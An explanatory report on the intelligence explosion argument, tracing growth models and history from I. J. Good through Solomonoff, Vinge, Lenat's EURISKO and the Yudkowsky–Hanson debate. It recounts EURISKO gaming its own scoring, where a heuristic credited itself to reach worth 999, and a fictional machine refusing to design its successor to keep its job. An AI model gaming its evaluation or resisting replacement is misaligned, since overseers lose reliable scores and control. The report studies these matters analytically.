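# Could one decisive insight set off an intelligence explosion? The argument from I. J. Good to 2026

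## What the argument says and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that comes from AI systems doing AI research, with years of advances arriving within months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term in a 1965 paper. In one version of the argument, AI research is missing only one idea, and finding it would start the explosion. Machines would then build better machines, which would build better ones again, until they far exceeded the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. AI of that kind is called superintelligence.

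The argument makes two claims, and either could be true while the other is false. The first is that a decisive insight, meaning one idea about how to build AI, could suddenly make it feasible for AI to improve AI, or could deliver superintelligence directly. The second is that each improvement would help so much with the next that the process would keep going instead of running down. Much of the evidence bears on only one of these claims. For example, a list of past breakthroughs is evidence about the first, while an estimate of how quickly research gets harder is evidence about the second.

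### The terms

Recursive self-improvement, in the sense that fits the argument best, means that AI systems improve AI systems and that the improved systems are better at making the next improvement. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected definitions from Good onwards and found that most terms in the field were used only by the author who coined them. "Recursive self-improvement" caught on, but with several meanings. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI into AI development, and others only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth or for development without humans. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses the term narrowly, for an AI system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*,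 uses it very broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. People who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement began years ago or has not begun.

"Intelligence explosion" also has more than one meaning. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it in the ordinary sense, the compression of years of progress into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, a property of equations. A software intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms, data and training methods alone, on a fixed stock of computer chips. Chan and colleagues single it out because a better program can be used for further research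 almost at once, while factories take years to produce better chips.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. People call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes, though they disagree about the units. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scheme, in which a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

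A paradigm is a basic way of building AI, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. A decisive insight might be a new paradigm, or a modest refinement of an existing one that carries AI over some threshold. Compute is the computing power developers use to train models, run them or test research ideas.

### The growth equation

The simplest way to see what "the feedback sustains itself" means is an equation for the capability I of the system that does the research:

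dI/dt = c · I^k

The left side is the speed at which capability grows. The constant c sets the general pace. The exponent k measures the feedback. When I rises by one percent, the speed rises by about k percent. Economists call such a number an elasticity. Ord works through the same equation but writes the exponent as r, which other authors use for a different quantity.

Dividing both sides by I gives growth in percentage terms, c · I^(k−1). This falls as I rises if k is below 1, stays the same if k equals 1, and climbs if k is above 1. Each doubling of capability takes 2^(1−k) times as long as the doubling before it. With c = 1, a starting capability I₀ = 1 and time in years, three values of k give three quite different histories:

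| k | Capability after t years | Length of the first three doublings, in years | Percentage growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 | falls |
| 1 | e^t | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | steady |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.50, 0.25, 0.125 | rises without limit |

At k = 0.5, capability increases by more each year than the year before, but its percentage growth rate falls. The rate is 100 percent a year at the start, 50 percent when capability has reached 4, and 33 percent when it has reached 9. It falls because diminishing returns, in which each further improvement takes more research effort than the last, outweigh the gain in research ability. At k = 1 the two balance exactly, and growth is exponential.

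When k = 2, rearranging the equation and integrating gives 1/I₀ − 1/I = c·t, so I = I₀/(1 − c·I₀·t). The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(c·I₀), where I becomes infinite. In the table, this happens after exactly one year, because half a year plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on adds up to one.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this infinity, and takes it as a sign that the model must fail somewhere before that date. One reason is that real AI development goes in rounds, since somebody or something has to design and train each new system. Suppose that k = 2 but each round takes six months and adds the square of current capability. Capability then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in two years. This growth is enormous but finite on every date, and Ord proves that it stays finite unless the length of the rounds shrinks towards zero quickly enough. A ceiling on capability would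 also end the process. Until the model fails, k above 1 means that every advance shortens the wait for the next one of the same proportion.

The value of k can also change as capability rises. Cunningham and colleagues warn that feedback can be self-sustaining at one level of capability but not at a higher one if the process runs into a bottleneck, an input or step that limits the pace however much the other inputs grow. The result would be a growth spurt, in which growth speeds up only temporarily.

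Progress could also be dangerously fast without k exceeding 1. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. That would already be an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense. The condition k > 1 refers more specifically to what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without growth in the human workforce, the supply of chips or any other outside input.

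Deciding what the variable I should measure is harder. In Ord's example, chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the usual rating scale, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. So the same progress gives a k of 0 on the first scale and 1 on the second. Economists often avoid this problem by defining I as efficiency, the amount of research labour that a fixed stock of chips can supply. Ten times the efficiency then means ten times as many AI researchers of the same quality. These researchers can at least be counted, but this measure leaves out any gain in how clever each one is.

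### Three things an insight could do

At minimum, an insight could raise capability once without changing k. For example, a system with k = 0.5 and I = 100 might be growing by 10 percent a year when an idea makes it ten times as efficient overnight, raising I to 1,000. The yearly gain rises from 10 units to about 32, but the growth rate falls from 10 percent to about 3.2 percent. The system's relative lead over a world without the idea also shrinks, from tenfold on the first day to a little over fourfold after 20 years and less than twofold after a century.

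Such a burst is not trivial. The system in this example would have needed 43 years to get to 1,000 by ordinary progress, and a field that skips 43 years in a night has had a momentous night. But no chain reaction follows. The value of k decides what the same jump is worth in the long run:

| k | Growth before the jump | Growth after a tenfold jump | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% a year | 3.2% a year | the tenfold lead shrinks |
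| 1 | 10% a year | 10% a year | the tenfold lead persists, worth 23 years |
| 2 | 10% a year | 100% a year | the date at which the formula fails moves from 10 years away to 1 |

A different kind of insight would let AI take over research. This changes the exponent, and a standard equation from the economist Charles Jones, which Ord applies to AI, makes it possible to say by how much. Write A for the efficiency of AI software and L for the number of researchers:

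dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. While humans do the research, L does not depend on A, and the feedback exponent is 1 − β. Once AI does the research, the workforce is the stock of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L grows in proportion to A. Substituting this raises the exponent to 1 + λ − β.

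With made-up values of λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, the handover raises k from 0.5 to 1.25, and progress becomes self-sustaining. With the same λ and β = 1, k rises from 0 to 0.75. Research is just as automated in this second case, and progress still feeds back into research, but the feedback runs down. It sustains itself only if λ exceeds β. Cunningham and colleagues point out more generally that full automation of AI research does not guarantee acceleration, although people often write as if it did. Chan and colleagues express the same threshold through the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Fully automated progress accelerates if r is above 1.

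An insight could bring about the handover by supplying an ability that research needs and present methods cannot produce. Anthropic describes the possibility, which it thinks unlikely, that more compute and data will never produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one. The field would then need a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the Transformer, the neural-network design that all current frontier models use. If AI takes over research bit by bit, with no missing ability to supply, the exponent can rise just as far without any decisive insight.

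The remaining possibility is that an insight makes existing hardware suddenly sufficient. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, but the best known method needs 200,000 to run one AI researcher as good as a human, so the company can run none. Then someone finds a method that needs a thousandth of the compute, or 200 chips per researcher. The company can run 500 researchers that same day. Its chips were an overhang, meaning a stock of hardware or knowledge already in place that a new idea could put to use at once. The internet would be an overhang of knowledge for the first AI able to read and understand it.

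An overhang makes the start of growth more abrupt but does not sustain it. *Superintelligence 6* treats overhangs as one-off events, and the example fits this view, because once every chip runs the new method, the company again depends on k and on buying more chips. The jump from zero to 500 researchers also requires that no slightly worse method was already running on those chips. If an earlier method had managed 400, the new one would have added only 100, about a good month's progress.

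### Sudden takeoff and recursive self-improvement are separate claims

Recursive self-improvement is different from a sudden jump in ability, but people often confuse the two because a takeoff that feeds on itself sounds abrupt. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, treats them separately. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) The group measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate one advance delivers at once. In computer chess, for example, it finds a jump of a little over five years in 2007. Strictly speaking, recursive self-improvement does not produce jumps of this kind, because each step comes only a little faster than the last. The group therefore lists the feedback loop and the possibility that intelligence rests on one simple algorithm as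 two arguments, each with its own objections.

Recursive self-improvement could begin without a sudden insight. AI that speeds up research slightly would help to build AI that speeds it up more. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, say that their analysis "does NOT depend on any discontinuous jumps". The blog post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains that a sudden takeoff requires an extra premise, that recursive self-improvement goes abruptly from impossible to possible. A nuclear chain reaction behaves like that, because almost nothing happens until all the parts are in place. Most technologies do not, and the feedback argument does not show whether AI would.

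A takeoff could also be sudden without self-improvement. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that around Einstein's level, small differences between minds make large differences in what they can achieve. Einstein's brain, for example, did not need three times as much training as an ordinary physics professor's. If AI is similar, a small design change by human engineers could produce a huge gain in capability.

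*Modelling Continuous Progress*, a sequel to the post on discontinuous progress, puts the two claims into one equation with a separate dial for each. Written out, it amounts to

dI/dt = I · (c + s · f(I) · I)

where c is now the effort that people put in, and f(I) is the share of its own intelligence that the system can usefully spend on improving itself. That share climbs from 0 to 1 as the system passes the level of AGI. One dial sets how steeply it climbs, and s sets how powerful self-improvement is once it works. In the terms of the simpler equation, k moves from 1 towards 2. The author assumed that end point, so the model is no evidence that real feedback would sustain itself. It does show how much the manner of the start matters. In one run with powerful self-improvement, scaled so that the world economy starts out doubling every 23 years, a gradual start gives doublings of about 9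 years, 4 years and 1 year. An abrupt start gives 23, 23 and then 1. The author calls the scaling to the real economy "irresponsible", and the particular numbers deserve no weight, but the contrast does not hang on them: the explosion at the end is much the same, and only the gradual start gives warning of it. Turning s down to 0.1 makes the takeoff much slower, even when self-improvement begins fairly abruptly.

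## 1959 to 1993: Good's argument and the first self-revising program

Good first published the argument on the last page of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the printed version of a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958. The lecture was about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, and nearly all of the paper deals with neurons. On the last page, Good supposes that engineers have built a good enough machine, for perhaps $100 million, and have put it to work designing a better one. An "explosion" would then "clearly occur". People would hand every problem of science and technology to the machines and would no longer need to work. Good thought this could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

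Good also expected the transition to be sudden. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it neared some "critical size", so there would be only a short time between having no very good machine and having a great many excellent ones. He favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers partly because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. The earliest version of the argument therefore already includes a threshold, but a machine crosses it by being big enough, without anyone needing a new idea at that point.

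The better-known version of the argument takes up a few lines near the start of a long paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design one better than itself. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that machines would soon be far more intelligent than people. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

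That condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because the machine's advice on how to control it is useful only if the machine is already disposed to give honest advice. Good did not pursue this problem. In 1959 he had wanted the builders to give the machine its aims, but here he relied on the machine to supply the method of control. Another writer had valued the economist J. M. Keynes at £100 billion, and Good put the machine's value at a million times that, though he said he was uncertain whether the figure should be positive or negative.

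Good answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, because there is an easier and more usual way of making human brains. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. The other objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good wrote that such a machine could still improve itself bit by bit by acquiring new equipment.

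### What Good thought was missing

Most of the 1965 paper is about the brain. Good believed that designing an ultraintelligent machine required a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, and he tried to supply a missing account of meaning and memory. Computers could already store the roughly ten million statements that a person might learn in a lifetime, but they could not find the right one at the right moment. Good thought that simulating human recall would be a big step towards ultraintelligence.

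Good started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that a thought is the activity of a large group of neurons, called a cell assembly. Good added smaller groups, called subassemblies, which different assemblies have in common and which can stay active after the assembly itself has died down. When someone hears a statement, a sequence of assemblies fires and leaves some subassemblies active, and these make certain later thoughts more likely. Good considered these active subassemblies the physical form of the statement's meaning. Two statements mean nearly the same thing if they leave similar subassemblies active. A clue brings back a memory through the subassemblies the two share.

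He argued that a brain or machine would need something of this kind simply to save space. Suppose people can word each proposition in 100 ways. A memory that stored wordings would need 100 entries for each proposition and 100 × 100 = 10,000 links for each pair of related propositions, whereas a memory that stored meanings would need only one entry per proposition and one link per pair.

The subassembly theory is the nearest thing in Good's work to a missing insight, but he did not treat it as the key to everything. He expected a large artificial neural network to pick up most of semantics for itself through reward and punishment, much as a child does, and he expected designers to reach the right settings by trial and successive approximation. In 2026 this looks like a good guess about the kind of machine, a very large neural network with a strong command of language. (He also thought that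 tiny radio transmitters might connect its neurons.)

His predicted dates were much worse. In 1958 he estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In a 1962 essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he guessed 1978. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century.

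### From a better machine to an explosion

Good's inference has a gap near the beginning. His definition compares the machine with any one person, but a whole research community would have built it, over decades. A machine that beats each member of that community could still design more slowly than all of them together. Good could have replied that the machine's owners would build more copies, which is reasonable, but the argument then depends on what copies cost.

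The larger gap in Good's argument comes after the first improvement. Suppose a machine with a capability of 100 designs one with 110, which designs one with 115, then 117.5, and so on, each gain half the size of the last. Every machine in this series can design a better one, as Good says, but none reaches 120. Or suppose each generation is 10 percent better than the one before, but the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the last. After 31 years there have been five redesigns and capability has risen by 61 percent, and the sixth redesign takes another 32 years.

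For an explosion, Good's argument also needs the premise that later improvements do not get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. Progress keeps speeding up in percentage terms only if k in the growth equation is above 1. Good wrote "clearly" and "unquestionably" where premises of this sort belong. The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the argument with such premises written out.

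Good was optimistic because he thought extra intelligence would add little to a machine's cost. In the 1962 essay, the hard part is building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would cost many times more, but matching the baby Newton, or better, would take only "a further small percentage increase in cost". People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. If Newton differs from other babies by a few percent of hardware, the steps near the human level are easy. But an intelligence explosion depends on the steps above Newton, and there are no examples to show how hard those are.

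Good saw some of this himself. In an endnote to the same essay, he raised the possibility that a brain with too many neurons would be impossible to organise well and would become "mentally unbalanced", just as businesses and countries can be too large. He preferred other explanations for why people are not cleverer, such as the weight of the head. He also considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling. He bet against it, but suggested that if there were one, specially bred human geniuses might break through it. The volume's editor added a different doubt, that even a very good artificial intelligence might take a very long time to solve some problems. The editor's example, psychical research, has aged badly, but the point that cleverness alone is not enough for some problems has held up.

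### Solomonoff's infinity point

Twenty years after Good's paper, Ray Solomonoff, who had spent most of his career on inductive inference (how a computer can learn general rules from data), quantified the feedback. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) lists milestones from the Dartmouth summer meeting of 1956 to a machine many times as capable as all computer scientists together. He called one milestone the most critical bottleneck: a general theory of problem solving, covering the processes people call creative or insightful. He thought it could take 1 to 50 years, and more probably 2 to 25. Once it existed, machines that improve themselves and machines that read English might need only five or ten more years, and human-level problem solving in several fields a few years after that.

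So Solomonoff's forecast does contain a decisive insight, or at least a decisive theory. But the explosion in his model comes later and has a different source. Machines of human ability join the community of computer scientists, the larger community makes computing cheaper, and cheaper computing buys more machine scientists. Let c be the size of the community, with the human one counted as 1, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. R is yearly spending on machine scientists, measured so that R = 1 would buy a second community of human size in one year at the starting price. Then:

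dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

In the first equation, the community grows by whatever the money buys. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the number of scientists. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733 (ln 2 divided by 4) because the cost of computing was halving about every four years with the human community alone. With twice as many scientists, it would halve every two years.

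Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives d²c/dt² = A · c · dc/dt. Integrating this from the starting values gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and the equation approximates the case k = 2. Solomonoff called the date on which c becomes infinite the infinity point. He calculated that it would come 4.62 years after the start for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. (Solving the equation exactly makes each about a tenth of a year shorter.) Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback rather than the money.

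To estimate a date, he guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. He equated the computer science community with 10,000 such brains, which would cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would give R = 0.1 and put the infinity point about 11 years later. He thought infinity "a bit high", but expected at least a hundredfold growth in that time, and compared the effect to receiving relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, lasers and computers in a single year.

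Everything here depends on the second equation. It assumes that a given number of scientists will go on halving the cost of computing every four years for ever, however many halvings have gone before. In the terms of Jones's equation, researchers never duplicate one another's work (λ = 1) and ideas never get harder to find (β = 0). Suppose instead that each doubling of x takes twice as much research as the last, so that β = 1, with everything else as in the case R = 0.1:

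| Years after the start | Size of the community in Solomonoff's model | Size if each doubling takes twice the research |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 9.8 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 10.9 | 100 | 3.7 |

For the first five years, an observer could hardly tell the two apart. Then one goes to infinity, while the other settles into ordinary exponential growth, doubling about every five years. Solomonoff acknowledged a weakness: costs had kept falling only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would follow.

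In an afterthought, he suggested that the model might be too cautious in one respect. He reasoned that two scientists who communicate badly do about twice the work of one, but the parts of a single large machine could immediately access one another's contents, so n times the capacity might yield far more than n times the science. This is the opposite of Good's worry about oversized brains, and neither man had data on the question.

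The milestones have not come in the order Solomonoff expected. He thought a general theory of problem solving was the bottleneck, but developers reached at least one later milestone without it, by building large language models that read English and take in much of what it says.

### Vinge's four routes and his dates

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the intelligence explosion its other common name, the singularity. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge called the second and third routes intelligence amplification. He expected them to be much easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution had already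 solved the hardest problems. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

Vinge imagined a small change, rather than a great theory, setting off the explosion and taking the researchers by surprise. They would protest that all their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they "were just tweaking some parameters". The software would take many false starts, so by the time it worked, the hardware would be substantially more powerful than a brain. This hardware overhang would make a small last step look enormous. The final insight may be trivial, because its effect depends on how much has accumulated before it.

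Vinge offered less argument than Solomonoff on whether the process would then keep speeding itself up. He thought greater intelligence would drive faster progress, and saw "no reason" why that progress would not include still more intelligent beings, on a still shorter time scale. He supported this with an analogy. Natural selection has to try things out in the world, whereas people can run the trial in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster, and machines would run such trials faster still. The analogy makes one large speed-up plausible, but it does not show that the speed-ups would continue or that each would come sooner than the last.

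Vinge was more careful about what counts as an improvement. He described a humanlike mind running a million times faster as weakly superhuman, but doubted that speed was the important thing. He suggested that a thousand years of a dog's thinking might not add up to one human insight. Solomonoff's c doesn't measure this difference because it counts scientists.

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. At the end of 2026 there is still no machine that far surpasses the best people at nearly everything, but his window has four years left, so his forecast has already held up longer than any of Good's did. Vinge also considered how it could fail. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had put hardware equal to the brain 10 to 40 years away, but a few thought that single neurons might do far more computing than people generally believed,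 which would leave computers short by as much as ten orders of magnitude. If so, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and superhuman intelligence would never arrive. In fact, computing kept getting cheaper well after that date.

### EURISKO, a program that could edit its own rules

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had already tried the idea at small scale before Vinge wrote. In the mid-1970s he wrote his doctoral program AM, the Automated Mathematician. It began with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, rules of thumb such as "look for extreme examples", and from these it reached arithmetic, prime numbers and a version of Goldbach's conjecture. It then found fewer good concepts, because its heuristics were about sets and it had moved on to numbers. The journalist George Johnson reported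 in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 percent to under 10 percent after the first 200 discoveries.

Lenat's remedy was an insight of the kind this argument is about. If the program needed new heuristics, it could discover them the same way it discovered everything else. Lenat conceived the resulting program, EURISKO, in 1976, and his main paper on it is *EURISKO* (1983). Every concept in EURISKO was a record with named fields, or slots, including one for its worth on a scale up to 1,000. Each heuristic was a record too, so heuristics could examine, change, combine and delete other heuristics. The program picked a topic, then a task from that topic's list, then a rule that might help, and afterwards recorded the resources the attempt had used and whether it had worked.

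In one case, a heuristic had succeeded so often that EURISKO, following another rule, tried to make it more general. It replaced an AND with an OR in the test that decides when the heuristic might apply. The new version was flagged as relevant much more often, but it never was relevant. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One of them, never to replace AND with OR in such a test, stayed in the system permanently. This was a small example of recursive self-improvement, because the program improved the part of itself that makes improvements.

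EURISKO became famous through a war game. In the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, players spend an imaginary budget on a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Each ship has some 50 design parameters and a fleet can have up to 100 ships, which gives far too many combinations to search blindly. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships, then left the program to evolve fleets and run simulated battles. It used 1,300 hours of computing time on a Xerox workstation. Johnson puts the number of battles at about 10,000, or about eight minutes each, which is within Lenat's range of 2 to 30 minutes.

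EURISKO's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the enemy's 20 giant ships destroyed 15 of EURISKO's in the first exchange and lost 5 of their own. That left 81 ships against 15, and EURISKO's fleet destroyed the rest within a few rounds. EURISKO won the tournament in July 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982 with fast ships that had no armour. Johnson reports that the organisers then threatened to end the tournament if Lenat won a third time, and he withdrew.

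The second win is the best evidence of feedback in the story, because something EURISKO had already learned helped it learn faster. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules appeared only a week or so before the event, too late for a search as long as the first year's. But EURISKO had kept a general lesson from 1981, that the best design is usually nearly but not quite extreme, and this quickly led it to one of the key ships.

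Lenat estimated that the credit was 60 percent his and 40 percent EURISKO's. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, he went through the results, threw out heuristics he thought invalid, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He credited the program with all the innovative designs, and himself with noticing the value of some of them and stopping errors that would have wasted "inordinate amounts of time". He readily called the program's discoveries loopholes, with little application to real navies. For example, the rules said that a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

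For decades outsiders could not check any of this against the program, and some doubted that it had worked as claimed. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* (November 2023), a programmer writing as White_Flame reported finding the code in Stanford's public archive. The user seveno4 has posted a copy of EURISKO that runs on a revived version of its old programming system. Outsiders can now use the code to check what the rules did, but it has no record of what Lenat threw away each morning.

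### Why the self-revision stalled

EURISKO did not set off an intelligence explosion, and Lenat was frank in his paper about the reasons. The first was the way he had written the heuristics. AM had worked by making small random-looking changes to short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp, and because Lisp is close to mathematics, a small change to a short definition often gave another sensible mathematical idea. But some heuristics had conditions or actions more than a page long, and changing a line in one of these nearly always produced rubbish. Lenat spent years splitting them into specialised slots, and the changes began to yield good rules only after the average piece had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. The program found some new slots itself, about one for every seven heuristics, but Lenat did most of the redesign and had to supply the language that made self-improvement possible.

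EURISKO's results were modest. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts. Two hundred were interesting, and 11 of those were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. When it worked on its own code, it found an inefficiency in a basic Lisp function and made occasional improvements, but most of its changes were useless or were bugs. Lenat had stored the program's main control loop in a form that EURISKO could rewrite, and this "has always resulted in bugs".

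Because the program could edit its own rules, it could also tamper with its own scoring. One new heuristic quickly rose to a worth of 999, and Lenat at first could not see why. Whenever the program made a valuable discovery, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. The program could have edited safeguards written as ordinary code in the same way, so Lenat finally set aside a small core that the rest of the system could not change. Another rule was to remove all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible, but the problem ended when that rule was among the first to be deleted.

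Lenat said hopefully in 1983 that valuable heuristics were now appearing. Two years later, Solomonoff wrote that Lenat had still not got the program to devise good heuristics for itself. The two accounts differ more in tone than in substance. EURISKO found some useful rules, but they did not make further rules easy enough to find for the process to continue without Lenat. This is strong evidence that letting a program edit its own rules is not enough by itself, though one program on 1981 hardware is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do.

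Lenat's diagnosis changed over the decade. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown still attributed AM's limit to its apparent inability to discover new heuristics. By 1987 Lenat had decided that the problem was a lack of knowledge. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, he and Edward Feigenbaum argued that competence comes mainly from specific knowledge, and that in unfamiliar situations a mind also has to fall back on general knowledge and on analogies from distant subjects. They also hypothesized that intelligence needs no "sophisticated, as-yet-unknown control structure", which directly contradicts the idea of a missing insight. In their view, researchers already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough, but their programs lacked facts.

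In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) asked why learning programs do not keep learning until they are generally intelligent. He answered that people learn at the edge of what they already know, so whoever knows little learns slowly. His earlier program, EURISKO, contained about ten thousand facts, while he estimated that a six-year-old knows about a billion. On this view, the feedback is real but too weak to matter until a program has enough knowledge, a threshold equivalent to Good's critical size but measured in facts instead of neurons.

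Lenat's answer was Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. It had half a million entries in 1989, and he expected a hundred times as many by the end of 1994, when it would become cheaper to let the system learn mostly on its own from online texts. He jokingly gave September 1, 1994, as the date on which machines would learn. People were still entering facts by hand long after that, and Cyc came up again when the economist Robin Hanson argued that AI needs a lot of knowledge more than a few big ideas.

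## 2008: Yudkowsky and Hanson on one big insight or many small ones

Lenat concluded from EURISKO that programs needed more facts, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought they needed to understand themselves better. In the early 2000s he proposed a "seed AI", a program that would begin with modest abilities but be designed from the start to understand and rewrite its own code. The forum encyclopedia page *Recursive Self-Improvement* defines seed AIs as systems that gain intelligence mainly by improving themselves, and adds that this would be harder for neural networks and hand-written projects like Cyc. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord credits the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky's work of 2001.

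Yudkowsky compared a new seed AI to a baby. It would stall almost at once if it had to improve itself alone, so programmers would help improve it until its own improvements were large enough to lead to others. Unlike EURISKO, a seed AI was supposed to understand what it was changing. If it set out to write a better algorithm for its memory, it would know which of its other tasks used memory, and therefore what would make the algorithm better.

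In 1996 Yudkowsky argued for an intelligence explosion with a question: if computing power doubles every eighteen months, what happens when computers do the research? By 2008 he considered this argument "horrifyingly naive". He replaced it with an account of several separate ways progress could jump, which he defended against the economist Robin Hanson in a long run of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book.

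Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local" rise in capability, which he called "FOOM". Within weeks or hours, one AI would become far more intelligent than anything else, and could then produce technology that would take people decades to develop. Hanson thought there was a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-written AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10 percent. But by Hanson's summary, both men thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, and that writing one by hand would take a few big insights and many small ones. They disagreed about how much the big insights would contribute.

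### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

A cascade is a series of developments in which each leads to the next. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky guessed that human intelligence arose this way. He suggested that modelling other apes' minds led to better models of one's own, then to language, then to politics, which rewarded outwitting rivals, though he was not committed to that order. In his account, selection pressure did not increase, but each easy step happened to make another easy step possible. In his other example, farming, settled farmers traded repeatedly and kept records of debts, which developed into writing. A cascade looks like a jump from far enough away, although none of its steps needs to be large.

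A cycle feeds its output back in as input. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split more atoms. This report uses m for the average number of further splittings that each one causes, because the physicists' symbol, k, could be confused with the exponent in the growth equation. Fermi calculated that m would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. With layer 57 in place, his team drew out the last control rod in stages, and each time the radiation rose and levelled off. Then they pulled the rod out another twelve inches, which brought m to 1.0006. This time the radiation kept rising, doubling every two minutes until Fermi stopped the reaction after 28 minutes.

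At m = 0.9994, one splitting leads to an average of about 1,667 splittings, counting itself (1/(1 − 0.9994)), and then the chain dies out. At m = 1.0006, the average number per generation doubles about every 1,155 generations until something changes the pile. Because the two values differ by only about a tenth of one percent, assuming that 57 layers would behave much like 56 would have been a terrible mistake.

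The same arithmetic applies to software. An optimizing compiler is a program that translates other programs into faster machine code, and a programmer can run one on its own source code. This usually speeds up the compiler only once, because the faster compiler still produces the same output. In *Recursion, Magic* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined a compiler that finds more improvements when it has more time. It becomes 20 percent faster than the original, then 24 percent, then 24.8 percent, and never exceeds 25 percent. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so m is 0.2. If each gain were 1.2 times the one before, the total would grow without limit.

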